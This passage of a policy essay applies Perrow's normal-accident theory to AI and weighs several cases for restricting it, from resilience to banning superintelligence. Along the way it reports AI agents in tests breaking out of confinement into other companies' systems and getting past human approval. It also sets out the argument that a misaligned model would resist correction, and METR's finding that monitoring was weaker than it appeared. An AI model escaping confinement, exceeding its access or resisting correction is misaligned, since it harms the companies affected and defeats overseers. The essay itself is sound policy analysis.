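This happened with the type of reactor used at Fukushima. In the 1970s critics warned that its containment, the last barrier against a release of radiation, was weaker than that of rival designs. As Perrow recounts, the chairman of what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that the design was more dangerous, but said that banning it "could well be the end of nuclear power" because it was already so widely accepted. In 2011, 23 American plants still used it, and it was not yet clear whether the weak containment had played an important part in the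 Fukushima accident.

Nuclear plants supplied about a third of Japan's electricity, and Perrow thought this dependence also gave their owners substantial power over the government that was supposed to regulate them. An AI provider whose models ran hospitals and payment systems would have similar influence.

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This dilemma is a reason to keep the old method in working order for uses of AI that might turn out to be dangerous. It does not justify rejecting every new use, since people often come to depend on a technology because it works. If the company above had kept eight employees instead of four, its backlog after 60 days would have been smaller, though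 still large, at 36,000 requests.

### The case that AI is here to stay

Bianchi and colleagues apply Perrow's theory to AI more directly than most, and they conclude that "Abandoning AI is not an option". They argue that AI is too closely tied to future economic development to stop, and that hopes for a better future usually involve better AI. The best argument for their view is that AI is a general method with many uses, most of them harmless, and abandoning it to prevent a few dangerous uses would mean losing the harmless ones too.

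They wrote before AI agents became common and expected no fatal risks from AI any time soon. They did mention one applicant in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations.

The argument works against abandoning AI as a whole, which few people propose, but it is much weaker against abandoning particular uses. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80% of the time, and suggest that the answer depends on what happens when it fails. By that standard, one can keep translation software and refuse to automate missile launches. The claim that AI is entangled with *future* growth is also a forecast, so society may lose less by giving up AI today than by giving it up later.

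### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions without relying on Perrow. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They reject "nonproliferation", which means policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models.

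Their practical objection is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher surveillance to enforce a limit. They also argue that a limit would leave fewer providers, so that one vulnerability could affect every product built on the same model. In Perrow's terms, a restriction meant to reduce catastrophic potential could create more common-mode connections. Supporters of restriction need an answer to this, and the best one is probably to limit how models are used rather than who supplies them.

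Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base an estimate on. They also think a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

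They expect businesses to screen out unreliable AI systems. A company would not give AI an important job until it had done less important ones reliably, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early on. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this argument because they occurred during tests, which are supposed to be part of that screening. The models reached other companies' systems before anyone had judged them ready for the job.

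Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better analogy for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but not power plants, because the harm from a careless plant falls mainly on the country that runs it. They add that the backlash to nuclear accidents is generally thought to have held nuclear power back. The German figures show how much harm such a backlash can do. But the analogy assumes that harm stays local, and an AI agent on the internet can do damage in another country within seconds. Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't support keeping AI in nuclear command.

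A speculative risk can still justify precautions that take few resources. Astronomers took the asteroid 2024 YR4 seriously while they waited for better measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they want governments to gather evidence and be ready to change course.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face propose giving up only one kind of AI, agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints. They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next up to these agents. They argue that the risk to people grows at every step.

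Their argument is about human control and doesn't depend on Perrow's two axes, but it raises similar worries. Nobody can list in advance what an agent without limits might do, and it has no set point at which it must wait. One of their examples is a false missile alarm in 1980, which people caught by checking other systems.

On the second chart, their proposal has the advantage of sacrificing little. An agent with limited permissions can do most of the work of a fully autonomous one, so much less is lost by giving up full autonomy than by giving up agents altogether. But the line is hard to draw and enforce. OpenAI meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they got out anyway. Human approval is a weak barrier too, as the tests of Claude Code showed. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would therefore also have to cover how securely companies confine their other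 agents.

### The case for banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had made a more uncompromising case for prohibition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

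Their argument starts from misalignment. Developers train a model until it behaves well, but they do not choose its goals directly and cannot yet identify them by inspecting the network. Good behaviour in training may therefore reflect goals that would produce different behaviour once the model is far more capable. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a model with such goals would have reasons to resist correction. If it outmatched people, they would not be able to correct it and try again.

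This danger differs from Perrow's normal accidents, in which several small failures combine by bad luck, because here one system competently pursues the wrong goal. The two arguments still reinforce each other, because engineers made many of Perrow's technologies safer by learning from accidents, and that method fails if the first serious accident is final. His theory also gives a reason to doubt that layered safeguards would work perfectly the first time.

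The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make this position American law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In Perrow's terms, this would mean abandoning superintelligence and sharply restricting the systems closest to it.

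The two halves differ greatly in what people would lose. A ban on superintelligence alone would not take away any service people now use, but *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill would also cover existing systems. If so, companies and their customers would face the harms of dependence described above, and the case for abandonment would have to be much stronger. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. That ban would affect fewer users, though legislators would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the help AI already gives researchers.

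Another objection is that other countries would keep developing frontier AI. Perrow answered a version of this in the 1980s, when American investors warned that strict safety rules would lose them the genetic engineering race with Japan. He replied that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought them from Japanese or American firms, so the losses would fall mainly on private investors. This is a good answer to worries about profits, but it does not help if the product could kill people everywhere, because a superintelligence built abroad would endanger the country that had banned it. A national ban would therefore reduce the danger only if other countries joined it or it slowed them down.

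Perrow was not optimistic about politics. *Risky business*, a review of his later work in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he accepted that his preferred solution was unrealistic and settled for reducing the size of the targets. The reviewer doubted that even this would happen if executives had other priorities and governments failed to regulate more vigorously. Both problems apply to restricting AI as much as to banning it.

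### Evidence on catastrophic risk

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is the most direct outside assessment of the danger from current models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was correct in claiming that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that aligns the models with people's intentions.

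METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR also believed Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covers one company and one kind of danger, so it does not show that the total risk from AI is low.

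These findings give little support for abandoning today's frontier models. They aren't very reassuring about later models, though, because if limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens as models become more capable.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, pieces of insulation had struck several shuttles without destroying them. The Ohio summary points out that this showed only that the risk was probably below one in five, when it needed to be far lower. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. With a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through all four would have been 41% (0.8⁴).

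On the second chart, rising capability moves frontier AI to the right, towards the abandon group, while growing dependence moves it up and away from that group. The best time to restrict a model is therefore before many people rely on it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was probably bearable because the models were so new. A test that a provider must pass before releasing a model has the same advantage, but only if someone has decided beforehand which results would block the release.
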